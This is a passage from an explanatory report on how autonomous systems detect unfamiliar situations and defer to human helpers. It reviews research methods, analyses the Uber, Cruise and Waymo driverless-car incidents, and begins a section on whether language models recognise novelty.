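If the helper is wrong 0.1% of the time, the threshold rises from 0.2% to 0.3%. If the answer also takes ten seconds and each second of waiting adds a loss of 1 unit, the right-hand side is 12 and the threshold becomes 1.3%. A loss of 1 unit per second is reasonable, since it corresponds to a 0.1% chance, each second, of an accident with a loss of 1,000 units.

The formula assumes that the system can wait for an answer. A car that will reach an obstacle in 1.4 seconds cannot wait ten seconds for one, so it needs something safe to do in the meantime. It has to choose between driving on and braking while it asks.

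These thresholds also show when a detector whose alarms are mostly false is still useful. Suppose the detector in the earlier example, whose alarms were right only 0.94% of the time, monitors a policy that acts wrongly in half of all new situations and almost never in familiar ones. The chance of an error after an alarm is then about 0.47%. That is high enough to justify asking a perfect, immediate helper, but not the slower one with a threshold of 1.3%. The calculation also applies the same small penalty to every request, but the real penalty grows when a fleet sends more requests than its helpers can answer.

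A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows $p$ to within a tenth of a percentage point for an event that has never happened. A system that errs towards asking usually loses less. With the perfect helper, acting alone when $p$ is 1% loses 8 units on average compared with asking, while asking when $p$ is 0.1% loses only 1 compared with acting alone.

### Steering back towards the familiar

Maguire and colleagues developed an emergency response that needs neither a helper nor any knowledge of what the obstacle is. They reasoned that if unfamiliar images cause a high reconstruction error in an autoencoder, actions that reduce the error should lead back to situations the policy can handle. For example, an aircraft that has trouble flying close to the ground can return to familiar conditions by climbing.

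Their method works as follows in the simulated car, which processes 20 images a second:

1. Before deployment, the autoencoder trains on 72,000 images from an hour of driving around the same map without obstacles.
2. During the test, the method fits a curve to the last 15 reconstruction errors and extends it seven frames into the future. If at least the last three predicted errors exceed a threshold, the method takes control.
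3. For the next 30 frames, or 1.5 seconds, it chooses the steering and the throttle or brake. After each action, it measures how fast the error is rising or falling and updates a statistical model of how this rate depends on the action.
4. It uses the model to choose the next action. In the first five frames it gives some preference to actions unlike those it has tried, and after that it takes whichever action the model predicts to be best. Older measurements count for less, because the situation is changing.

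This is a form of Bayesian optimisation, a technique for finding good settings in very few trials. The goal is to slow the error's growth, because reducing the error may be impossible. For example, if the car cannot get around an obstacle, the error will rise as the car approaches, but braking slows the rise.

The researchers tested nine scenarios with obstacles that included four cars, a motorcycle and a cash machine. At 20 km/h, with 20 runs per scenario, the car avoided a collision in 71% of runs, compared with 24% when it chose actions at random and none when it kept driving. At 30 km/h, the researchers triggered the response by hand so that both methods started from the same place. The car then avoided a collision in 68.8% of runs, compared with 25% when it chose actions at random. Results for individual scenarios at that speed ranged from 25% for a car on a curved road to 90% for a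 garbage container.

The large advantage over random actions shows that the error contains useful information about what to do. But the experiment omits an obvious comparison with braking as hard as possible after every alarm. On average, the detector responded when the car was about 8 metres from the obstacle. A real car on a dry road, slowing by 7 m/s each second, needs about 2.2 metres to stop from 20 km/h and 5 metres from 30 km/h. If the simulated car brakes similarly, full braking would probably have prevented most of these collisions, because every obstacle was stationary. A response worked out on the spot might be more useful against a moving obstacle or with another vehicle close behind, but the tests included neither.

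Maguire and colleagues chose a separate alarm threshold for each scenario, between 29 and 38, after looking at the normal errors there. A deployed car could store a threshold for every street it has driven, but it wouldn't have one for a new street. A single threshold of 38 would have delayed the alarm in scenarios with lower thresholds, while one of 29 might have caused false alarms elsewhere. The researchers also suggest setting the threshold at the level that 99.5% of normal errors stay below, which gives 35.65 in the first scenario, close to the 35 they chose by hand. At 20 frames a second, however, a normal error would exceed such a level about once every ten seconds. Requiring three high predictions should prevent some of the resulting false alarms, but the paper doesn't report how many remain.

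A more fundamental flaw is that the error also falls when the car turns its camera away from the obstacle. In some runs, the error dropped sharply when the car turned towards the next lane and the obstacle left the image. This worked because the car did go around the obstacle. But the error would drop just as much if the front of the car turned away from a pedestrian while its side was still sliding towards them. Cameras on all sides, or a memory of where the obstacle was, would prevent this mistake. The method would still favour familiar images, though, including one of an empty oncoming lane that a lorry could soon enter.

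### Planning with models that disagree

Caution doesn't have to wait for an alarm. A planner can count uncertainty as one of the costs of an action, so that the car gives an unfamiliar object more room from the moment it appears. Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, tested this on a simulated vehicle that has to reach a goal without hitting a moving pedestrian. At each step, the planner compares 11 possible movements. Five networks each predict the chance of a collision 20 times, with different parts of the network switched off at random, which gives 100 predictions per movement. The planner then chooses the movement with the lowest cost:

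$$200 \times \text{variance of the predictions} + 25 \times \text{average prediction} + 2 \times \text{seconds to the goal}$$

Suppose two movements both have an average predicted collision risk of 10%. The first passes close to the pedestrian and reaches the goal in 5 seconds, but its predictions have a variance of 0.04. The second makes a detour that takes 2 seconds longer, and its variance is only 0.001. The costs are 20.5 and 16.7, so the vehicle takes the detour. Without the variance term, the costs would be 12.5 and 16.5, and the vehicle would pass close to the pedestrian.

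The researchers trained the vehicle with clean observations and then added noise, dropped a fifth of the observations, or hid the pedestrian's position or speed. Uncertainty was 2 to 7 times as high in all four cases. In three of the cases, the cautious planner had fewer collisions than the same planner without the variance term. When observations were missing at random, the two planners had about the same number of collisions, but the cautious one reached the goal sooner.

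The method did not detect every change that a person might call new. When the researchers replaced cooperative pedestrians with ones who made no effort to avoid the vehicle, uncertainty hardly rose. Lütjens and colleagues suggest that the networks may have generalised to this behaviour, or that their uncertainty estimates were too low.

Lütjens and colleagues built on an earlier method that penalised uncertainty more at higher speeds, which encourages a vehicle to slow down. They dropped the link to speed because slowing down or stopping is not always safe, for example on a motorway. They also prefer gradual avoidance to a sudden switch to a safety controller, which can make driving uncomfortable and unpredictable. However, too much caution during training can prevent a vehicle from learning at all. When the penalty for uncertainty was constant and an obstacle was close ahead, training got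 stuck on a policy that crashed in 80% of runs. They solved this by rewarding uncertain actions early in training and penalising them later, which is acceptable only where crashes are harmless.

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, applied a similar idea to whole driving plans. They trained an ensemble to imitate an expert driver. Each model $q_k$ scores a plan $y$ by how likely the expert would be to drive that way in scene $x$. Apart from a term for reaching the destination, the most cautious version chooses

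$$y^* = \operatorname{argmax}_{y} \; \min_k \; \log q_k(y \mid x)$$

The system can choose the plan whose lowest score across several models is highest. Suppose three models in an unfamiliar roundabout give the plan "drive straight across" scores of −1, −2 and −12, and the plan "slow down and follow the curve" scores of −4, −4 and −5. A planner that used each plan's highest score would drive straight across, while one that used the lowest score or the average would follow the curve.

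All the training data came from one simulated town without hills, roundabouts or unusually angled turns. The table shows how often cars reached their destination on roads with these features without an accident or traffic violation.

| New kind of road | One model | Most favourable model | Average of the models | Least favourable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual turns | 74% | 69% | 84% | 87% |
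| Hills | 70% | 75% | 98% | 88% |
| Roundabouts | 20% | 6% | 38% | 42% |

Each road type had only 40 to 70 runs, so the small differences between the last two columns may be due to chance. Both cautious versions did better than a single model on every type of road. The ensemble's disagreement also gave useful warning of a crash four seconds ahead, while a single model's likelihood did not. But even the best planner failed in more than half of its roundabout runs. None of the models had been trained on roundabouts, so the plans they scored highly may often have included no good ones. Filos and colleagues conclude that a car in this position should ask a human driver to take over or switch to a safe policy.

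### Filters that treat uncertainty as failure

A safety filter checks each action before a robot carries it out and replaces any that would be unsafe. It can protect any policy, including a human operator with a joystick. If the filter uses a world model to predict the consequences of actions, it inherits that model's mistakes. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car, where the world model had no training data from inside one of two forbidden areas. The model predicted that if the car drove into that area, it would be back in a safe place in the next image, so a filter relying on this prediction would have allowed the manoeuvre.

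Their solution is to count a highly uncertain prediction as a failure, whatever it shows. Let $\ell(z)$ be a safety margin that is negative if the predicted situation $z$ is a known kind of failure, $u$ the epistemic uncertainty of the prediction, and $\epsilon$ a threshold. The new margin is

$$\tilde\ell = \min\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u)\}$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. It is negative if the robot has failed or if the prediction is too uncertain. The filter then looks further ahead. Leaving out a discount factor, it gives each situation the value

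$$V(z) = \min\{\tilde\ell,\; \max_a V(z')\}$$

where $z'$ is the situation that follows action $a$. A negative value means that the robot will end up in a failure or an unfamiliar situation even if it does its best to avoid both. If an action would bring the value down to almost zero, the filter substitutes the action that keeps the value highest. It therefore intervenes while there is still a way back.

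Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction, a way of calibrating a score on held-out examples. In simplified form, the method is to record a high value of the uncertainty for each normal run and sort these values. With 99 runs and a tolerance of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest value. A new run from the same source then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it. Like any threshold set from normal data, this one limits only false alarms.

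In a simulated test, a robot arm had to pull out the middle one of three stacked blocks without dropping the top one. The table shows the results from 1,000 starting positions.

| What the filter avoids | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and high epistemic uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
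| Known failures and high total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Avoiding epistemic uncertainty as well as known failures reduced the failure rate from 30% to 20%, but required many more interventions. The last filter, which also reacted to randomness that more data would not remove, failed slightly less often but left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished. The researchers also tested their filter on a real robot arm playing Jenga. When they replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, it fell less often with their filter than with one that considered only known failures.

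Seo and colleagues assume that the robot starts in a safe, familiar situation and that no unknown disturbance occurs while it works. Their filter is therefore suited to unfamiliar situations that the robot would cause itself, for example by pulling a Jenga block in an odd way. If a mattress falls from a lorry in front of a car, the situation is unfamiliar whatever the car does. Every action may then look uncertain, leaving the filter with no good action to substitute.

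### What theory promises about deferral

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, asked whether an agent could avoid causing a disaster that its designers cannot describe. Their idealised agent weights each of its possible world models by how well it explains past observations. It selects models from the highest weight down until their combined weight exceeds a share $\beta$ of the total. It then looks for the policy with the best worst-case outcome across the selected models.

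Suppose four models have weights of 0.7, 0.2, 0.08 and 0.02. Driving past a raised palm is worth 0.9 in the first model, 0.8 in the second and 0.1 in the third, while stopping is worth 0.5 in all four. If $\beta$ is 0.85, the agent considers only the first two models and drives on, because driving on is worth at least 0.8 in both. If $\beta$ is 0.95, it also considers the third, so the worst case for driving on falls to 0.1 and the agent prefers to stop.

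At each step, the agent may also defer to a mentor, who then chooses the action. The more reward the agent expects the mentor to achieve compared with its own worst case, the more likely it is to defer. If its worst case is zero reward whatever it does, it always defers.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given event $E$. The proof uses an imaginary world that is identical to the real one until $E$ happens, after which the reward is zero forever. As long as $E$ hasn't happened, no observation can distinguish this world from the real one, so the evidence never favours the real one over it. If $\beta$ is high enough to keep the imaginary world in the set, the worst case for causing $E$ is zero reward. The agent will then choose something else or defer. If $w_E$ is the weight that the agent gives this imaginary world at the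 start, the probability that the guarantee holds throughout the agent's life is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

Designers need only a limit on the computation required to recognise $E$. They do not have to define $E$ or even think of it. But if $w_E$ is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta$ to be at least 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter note that a long initial period under the mentor's control could increase $w_E$.

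The guarantee covers only events that have never happened before, and the mentor can still cause them. It also requires the real world to be among the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter show that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of deferring approaches zero, but not how long either takes. A computer could run the agent only with very simple models. On the AI Alignment Forum, Cohen (michaelcohen, 2020) added that it wasn't clear how useful the agent would be once it was pessimistic enough to be safe. Rohin Shah warned in a comment on that post that the agent might end up always deferring.

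*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a different setting, in which an agent receives a series of inputs and either acts or asks a mentor. The agent aims to get through the whole series without an irreparable mistake. A small risk at every step is not good enough, because a 0.1% chance of catastrophe at each of 1,000 steps leaves only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

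Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent can transfer advice between similar inputs. If the mentor recommended an action for input $x'$, using it for $x$ may increase the risk by at most

$$L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

where $\lVert x - x' \rVert$ is the distance between the two inputs and $L$ is a constant.

Their first result is that, even with this assumption, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could have avoided one with certainty. Their second result also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples. The agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor then approaches zero as the series gets longer. The share of steps on which it asks also approaches zero, although the number of questions can keep growing. For example, an agent that asked 100 questions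 in 10,000 steps and 1,000 in a million would have reduced its rate from 1% to 0.1%.

The assumption about similar inputs is reasonable for many obstacles. It is doubtful for Koopman's two stop signs, where almost identical images require different actions. It may still hold there if distance is measured between features instead of pixels, and some set of features clearly separates a fixed sign from one that a worker is holding. The theory by Plaut and colleagues also assumes that the mentor's choice depends only on the input that the agent receives. In the experiment by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, the adviser knew what the pipes were made of and the agent did not, so the theory does not cover that adviser. The theory also assumes that the mentor answers immediately, so it leaves out any harm caused by delay.

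### Language models that ask or choose a fallback

An instruction can be unclear even when every object in the room is familiar. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) describes a robot told to put a bowl in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter. A language model proposes several actions and gives each a probability. The robot keeps the actions above a threshold and acts if only one remains. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

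Conformal prediction again sets the threshold. Suppose the developers have 99 example tasks and want the remaining actions to include the correct one at least 90% of the time. They record the probability the model gave the correct action in each task, sort these values from highest to lowest, and use the 90th as the threshold. If it is 0.2, a robot with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 for the two bowls asks for help because both options remain, and one with 0.85 and 0.1 acts because only one does.

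The 90% applies only to tasks from the same source as the examples. The method is therefore well suited to ambiguity, but less suited to events unlike any of the examples. In a new kind of emergency, the language model might give a high probability to one wrong action, and the robot would carry it out without asking.

Language models can also help select a robot's fallback. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha et al., 2024) combines a fast detector with a slower language model. The detector compares a description of the current scene with earlier ones. If the scene is unusual, the language model assesses whether this matters and which prepared fallback would be suitable. Meanwhile, the controller keeps the robot on a path from which all the fallbacks are still possible.

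If a language model takes three seconds to answer, a car at 50 km/h travels about 42 metres in that time and could pass the only safe place to pull over. The model's general training may let it recognise that a traffic light on the back of a lorry does not control the road. But it can choose well only if its description of the scene is accurate and engineers have prepared a suitable fallback.

### Adapting during deployment

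After the immediate danger has passed, a system can learn from the event. Filos and colleagues tested a version of their planner that asks for a demonstration whenever its models disagree too much, and then updates the models. On the roads where the original planner had done worst, the new version's success rate rose with the number of demonstrations. The demonstrations came from the simulator's autopilot, which was always available. The researchers warn that the method needs many demonstrations and can make the models forget what they learned earlier.

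*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* describes robots that adapt without an expert. When the world model's predictions get worse, the robot starts training again on its new experience. The delay is much too long for an emergency:

- A simulated walking figure with a weakened joint took about 2 minutes to recover most of its performance.
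- A simulated four-legged robot with slower motors in one leg took about 4 minutes to walk steadily again, and tripped repeatedly in the meantime. In one run it never recovered, and the method eventually gave up.
- A real model car, a tenth of full size, took about 8 minutes to drive steadily after it moved from simulation to a real track. It crashed during this time, and took roughly half an hour to do as well as it had in simulation.

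The researchers then put socks on the model car's rear wheels to make them slip. The car's reward fell by about 20%, and it learned to drive slightly slower. The average prediction error hardly changed, but the error in predicting the car's turning speed clearly rose. A detector that averages many measurements can therefore miss a change that affects only one of them.

The robots train only on experience from after the change. This helps when old habits have become dangerous, such as taking corners at the speed that worked before the socks were added. But a car trained this way may have to relearn how to drive on dry roads after a week of snow. The paper acknowledges that a system using reinforcement learning usually has to make a mistake several times before it stops making it, which rules out unrestricted learning in most real settings.

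How long a system should keep adapting depends on where it is. In the paper's examples, a damaged inspection robot in a factory needs to learn only enough to reach a safe place and wait for a mechanic, because further experiments could damage the equipment around it. A stuck rover on another planet has no mechanic to wait for, so it may have to keep trying even if that risks further damage.

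## What happened when driverless cars met situations they were not prepared for?

Driverless cars have failed on public roads in ways that test many of the ideas above. In Tempe, Arizona, a car's software never recognised the pedestrian the car was about to hit. In San Francisco, a car made a collision much worse by pulling over afterwards, and two years later a fleet held up traffic because too many cars requested help at once. Recognition and response can both fail in the same accident. Asking whether the car needed better information or needed to use its information better helps to tell the two failures apart.

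### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the software's decisions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

Uber's software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It predicted where the object would go from its earlier positions and from the usual goal of its class, such as following the lane. But whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded that object's earlier positions. It also treated every "other" object as stationary.

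| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
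| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The woman was walking across the road the whole time. The software could predict a crossing from a person's movement only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, which it never did with her. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The car had enough room to stop. At 3.9 seconds before the crash, it was about 74 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h). Braking at 7 m/s², the hardest the software allowed, would have stopped it in about 29 metres, plus some distance while the brakes took hold.

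A person pushing a bicycle is a combination of familiar parts, but the changing labels were a sign that the software could not classify the combination. These changes resemble disagreement within an ensemble, except that the conflicting answers came from successive moments instead of separate models. A novelty detector could have used them to slow the car down. Instead, each time the label changed, Uber's software erased the evidence that the object was moving. That evidence would have been useful whatever the object was, because software can predict a collision with something crossing the car's lane without identifying it.

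The software also failed to respond properly once it detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact. It held back from braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. By then, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, and the design did not allow hard braking just to make a collision less severe. The software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

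Uber relied on the human operator to handle such emergencies, but she was looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing cause. The car also had Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which could have served as an independent monitor, but Uber switched it off whenever the self-driving software was active.

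Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as permitted even when that can only reduce the force of a crash. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new version would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. This claim is plausible, but the developers had already studied the accident in detail, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle another unfamiliar object.

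### Are emergency scenes "edge cases"?

In a letter to developers of driverless cars dated 8 July 2026, the US vehicle safety regulator described a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency services (National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. Some had failed to recognise and respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

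NHTSA called this a "functional insufficiency", the term from ISO 21448. It also ruled out rarity as an excuse, writing that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". It told developers to focus on the problem and said it would meet them by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

NHTSA is right that such scenes are common, at least for a large fleet. Waymo has nearly 4,000 cars, according to Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*. If each met an emergency scene only once a month, the fleet would meet about 130 a day. Developers could have foreseen these scenes. Flares and cones are easy to list, and engineers can now request things like smoke from a generator such as the Waymo World Model. These failures are therefore better evidence that developers left known gaps open than that simulators cannot reproduce such scenes.

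The letter doesn't give the number of incidents or compare it with the number of scenes that cars passed without trouble. It also doesn't distinguish failures of recognition from failures of response. A car that blocks an ambulance may have missed it, or may have detected it and stopped in the wrong place. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions a Waymo car in Dallas that partly blocked the route of fire engines going to a burning block of flats. Local reports of the blockage alone aren't enough to tell which kind of failure it was. Waymo did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment on the letter.

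Four days before the letter, two Waymo cars had hit fireworks in San Francisco. Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I’m home* describes a video of one car, with a passenger inside, driving into a junction where a large firework was burning. The car tipped the firework over, and it shot projectiles at cars, homes and people on the pavement. The other car, which was empty, drove into a firework elsewhere in the city and caught fire. Waymo reported no injuries in either case.

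The videos don't show whether the software missed the fireworks or detected them and treated them as harmless. Better detection would help in the first case, but in the second the software would need to learn that a small, bright object can be dangerous. *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (Maxwell, 2026) refers to the city's "usual barrage" of illegal fireworks, so a local developer could have expected this situation too on 4 July.

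### Pulling over with a pedestrian under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and drove away. The impact sent her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next, using investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

The taxi could have avoided hitting her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. By the time it reacted, its software was no longer tracking her as a pedestrian, but it detected that something was in the road and braked for it. Koopman counts this response as one of the things that went right, although it came too late to prevent the collision.

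The Cruise robotaxi hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), ran over her with a front wheel and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it moved off again, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. The software had misclassified the frontal impact as a side impact, and its prepared response to a side impact was to pull over. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, but the software did not recognise this because its estimate of the car's location was wrong. A camera showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software never identified them. The car stopped early only because a wheel was slipping against her body. Koopman writes that it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

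Cruise's fallback of pulling over went wrong. Engineers call the goal of such a fallback a "minimal risk condition", although Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop and does not guarantee the lowest risk. Cruise's software chose between pulling over and staying put by the type of collision, so the fallback relied on the same misreading of the scene that had made it necessary. Staying put by default would not have required the software to identify the type of collision.

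Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that waiting for their confirmation could have prevented the dragging entirely. Waiting a few seconds for staff to connect and perhaps half a minute for them to look would have done little harm compared with moving a car with a person underneath it. However, a car stopped in its lane blocks traffic, and Cruise was already in conflict with the city over cars that obstructed roads and emergency crews.

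In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise estimated that this fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have one to ten such collisions on average in 100 million miles, and a small test fleet would probably have none. Its developers could still guard against them, without having thought of this sequence of events, by adopting a rule that a car must not move after a possible collision with a person until someone has checked. Cruise's own remedy was narrower, an update to the collision-detection software that would have kept the car stationary on 2 October.

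NHTSA later said that two of Cruise's reports on the crash had omitted the dragging. Such omissions make it harder for other developers to learn about a failure their own cars may share.

### When a whole fleet asks for help

Waymo's cars waited for human confirmation in some situations, which caused a different problem in December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but occasionally ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go.

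Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals on the Saturday of the power cut. But requests from the cars to staff rose sharply, staff could not answer them quickly enough, and the delays made the existing congestion worse. Police were directing traffic at some junctions, and the city advised residents to stay at home. Waymo eventually paused its service, told its cars to pull over, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

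These cars had encountered dark traffic signals before, and Waymo says its confirmation procedure had worked during smaller power cuts. The company had not prepared for so many requests at the same time. A count of unanswered requests across the fleet could have revealed this problem, but a novelty detector that examines one car's camera images could not, because each image might show only a familiar dark signal.

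The workload is easy to calculate. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars, each car makes one request an hour, and each answer takes a helper 30 seconds. The average number of busy helpers is

$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 1 \times 30}{3{,}600} \approx 8.3$$

If each car makes twelve requests an hour during the power cut, the same calculation gives 100 helpers. A company that employs 20 has more than twice as many as it needs on an ordinary day, but only a fifth of what it needs during the power cut.

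The delay is much more than five times the usual one. Twenty helpers can give 2,400 answers an hour, so each of the 1,000 cars gets one every 25 minutes. At twelve requests an hour, a car drives for 4.5 minutes between requests and spends half a minute getting an answer, so it waits in the queue for the other 20 minutes. At any moment, about 800 cars are waiting for a helper. If they wait in traffic lanes, they also block one another, which may lead to more requests.

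These numbers are invented, since Waymo did not say how many requests it received, how many people answered them or how long they took. Before Waymo published its explanation, the legal scholar Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the cars might have lost their wireless connections or rejected the helpers' advice, or that the company might have managed the queue badly. Waymo has since confirmed that requests piled up, but bad queue management could still have made the delays longer. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so helpers may need to free the car at the front of a line first instead of answering requests in the order they arrive.

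Senator Markey's office (2026) reported in a letter to NHTSA that companies' standards and qualifications for remote staff vary widely, but better training is unlikely to solve a fivefold shortage of staff. Waymo's remedy was to reduce requests by giving every car information about regional power cuts, so that it can cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. In the example, reducing requests from twelve an hour to two would cut the average number of busy helpers to about 17, which 20 people might manage.

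One decision by a person can replace thousands of separate answers, but a wrong decision affects every car at once. If the fleet is told to treat unlit traffic lights as four-way stops, every car must also recognise junctions where a police officer is directing traffic.

A fix for power cuts may not help when something else disrupts the streets. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, Waymo's cars got stuck in heavy traffic in the Presidio, a park beside the Golden Gate Bridge. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of cars were stranded, and some ran out of power and needed towing. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* puts the number at about a dozen. Entrepreneur, citing the *New York Times*, says some people were stuck behind Waymo cars for more than three hours.

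Waymo told Gazetteer SF that unplanned road closures had contributed to the congestion. More than 100,000 people were at the waterfront, so traffic would have been heavy even without robotaxis, and none of these reports measures how much the cars added. But human drivers in a jam can agree to let someone reverse out, and drivers in the Presidio had nobody in the Waymo cars to negotiate with.

Waymo has also withdrawn cars deliberately. SlashGear reports that in 2026 Waymo suspended some services and recalled its software after a car encountered a flooded road in San Antonio. It also paused motorway rides nationwide while it updated the software for construction zones. Suspending a service is a sensible fallback for a fleet when the company has time to decide, but it does not clear cars already blocking a road.

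### Fewer crashes and stranger failures

According to Entrepreneur, Waymo says its cars cause 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo calculated this from its own data, and SlashGear says the comparison is with average human drivers who cover the same distance in the same cities.

The improvement would be large even if the true reduction were considerably smaller, but the estimate is the company's own and depends on which human driving it uses for comparison. Cars that drive the same distance in the same city may still differ in the streets, weather and time of day they drive in, and the human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. Deaths are even harder to compare because they are so rare. Kalra and Paddock's figures work out to about one death per 100 million miles of human driving, and Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles in total when the company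 described the power cut.

A 94% reduction in serious crashes is compatible with everything that went wrong in San Francisco. Out of every 100 serious crashes, six would remain, and all six could happen in situations that any attentive person would have handled easily. People tend to notice such failures because a human driver would not have made them, but they don't see the crashes that driverless cars avoid.

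Crash statistics also omit harm that involves no crash, such as a three-hour traffic jam or a patient's death because a stationary robotaxi delayed an ambulance. NHTSA's complaint about emergency scenes and Waymo's safety figure may therefore both be correct.

A good average crash rate is less reassuring about events that affect the whole fleet. Suppose a fleet prevents 94 serious crashes a year, but has a 1% chance each year of meeting a condition that makes its shared software cause 1,000 serious crashes. That risk adds an expected 10 crashes a year, so the fleet is still much safer than human drivers on average. But there is a 95% chance that five years will pass without the event, and the fleet's crash record for those years would look the same as if it didn't have the fault.

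Developers can look for some of these faults by rehearsing emergencies. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley have called for developers and local officials to plan together for emergencies, including lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and roads blocked by the cars. A company could, for example, simulate a city-wide power cut, have its real support staff answer the cars' requests, and measure how long the cars wait.

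## Do language models notice that a situation is unfamiliar?

The developers of a driverless car can search their simulator for garbage containers to find out whether the car has trained with them. Finding out what is new to a large language model, a network that learns to predict text and then to follow instructions and carry out tasks, is much harder. Researchers mostly test narrower abilities, such as declining a question that has no answer or working out the rules of a newly invented game. The best models have become very good at the games, but there is much less evidence that they stop or ask because a situation is unfamiliar.

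### What is outside the training distribution?

Companies train language models on much of the public internet, then in simulated task environments where a model earns reward for succeeding at tasks such as repairing software or using an imitation website. Almost any long request is new as a sequence of words, but most requests only combine familiar parts. Outsiders usually can't search the training data, so even specialists have to guess whether a request is unfamiliar. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, suggest that a question about whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier "may be unlikely in the training data", although it resembles a well-known riddle.

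Training may also cover a test without the testers knowing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which designs reasoning tests for AI, gives an example in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Its earlier puzzles were small coloured grids, which models receive as numbers. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt didn't name the puzzles or explain which number stood for which colour, but the model's written reasoning used the right colours. The foundation concludes that its puzzles were well represented in the training data. It adds that a developer could have a model generate and solve millions of similar tasks and train on the solutions. Even a secret puzzle might then closely resemble something in training.

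Researchers can avoid part of this problem by testing a model on something it can't have trained on, such as an event that happened after its data were collected or a game built later and kept private. They can also ask questions that leave out a fact needed for the answer, which no training data would supply. But these questions may be of a familiar kind, so they test whether a model recognises the limits of its knowledge, not whether it recognises novelty.

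### Questions without a good answer

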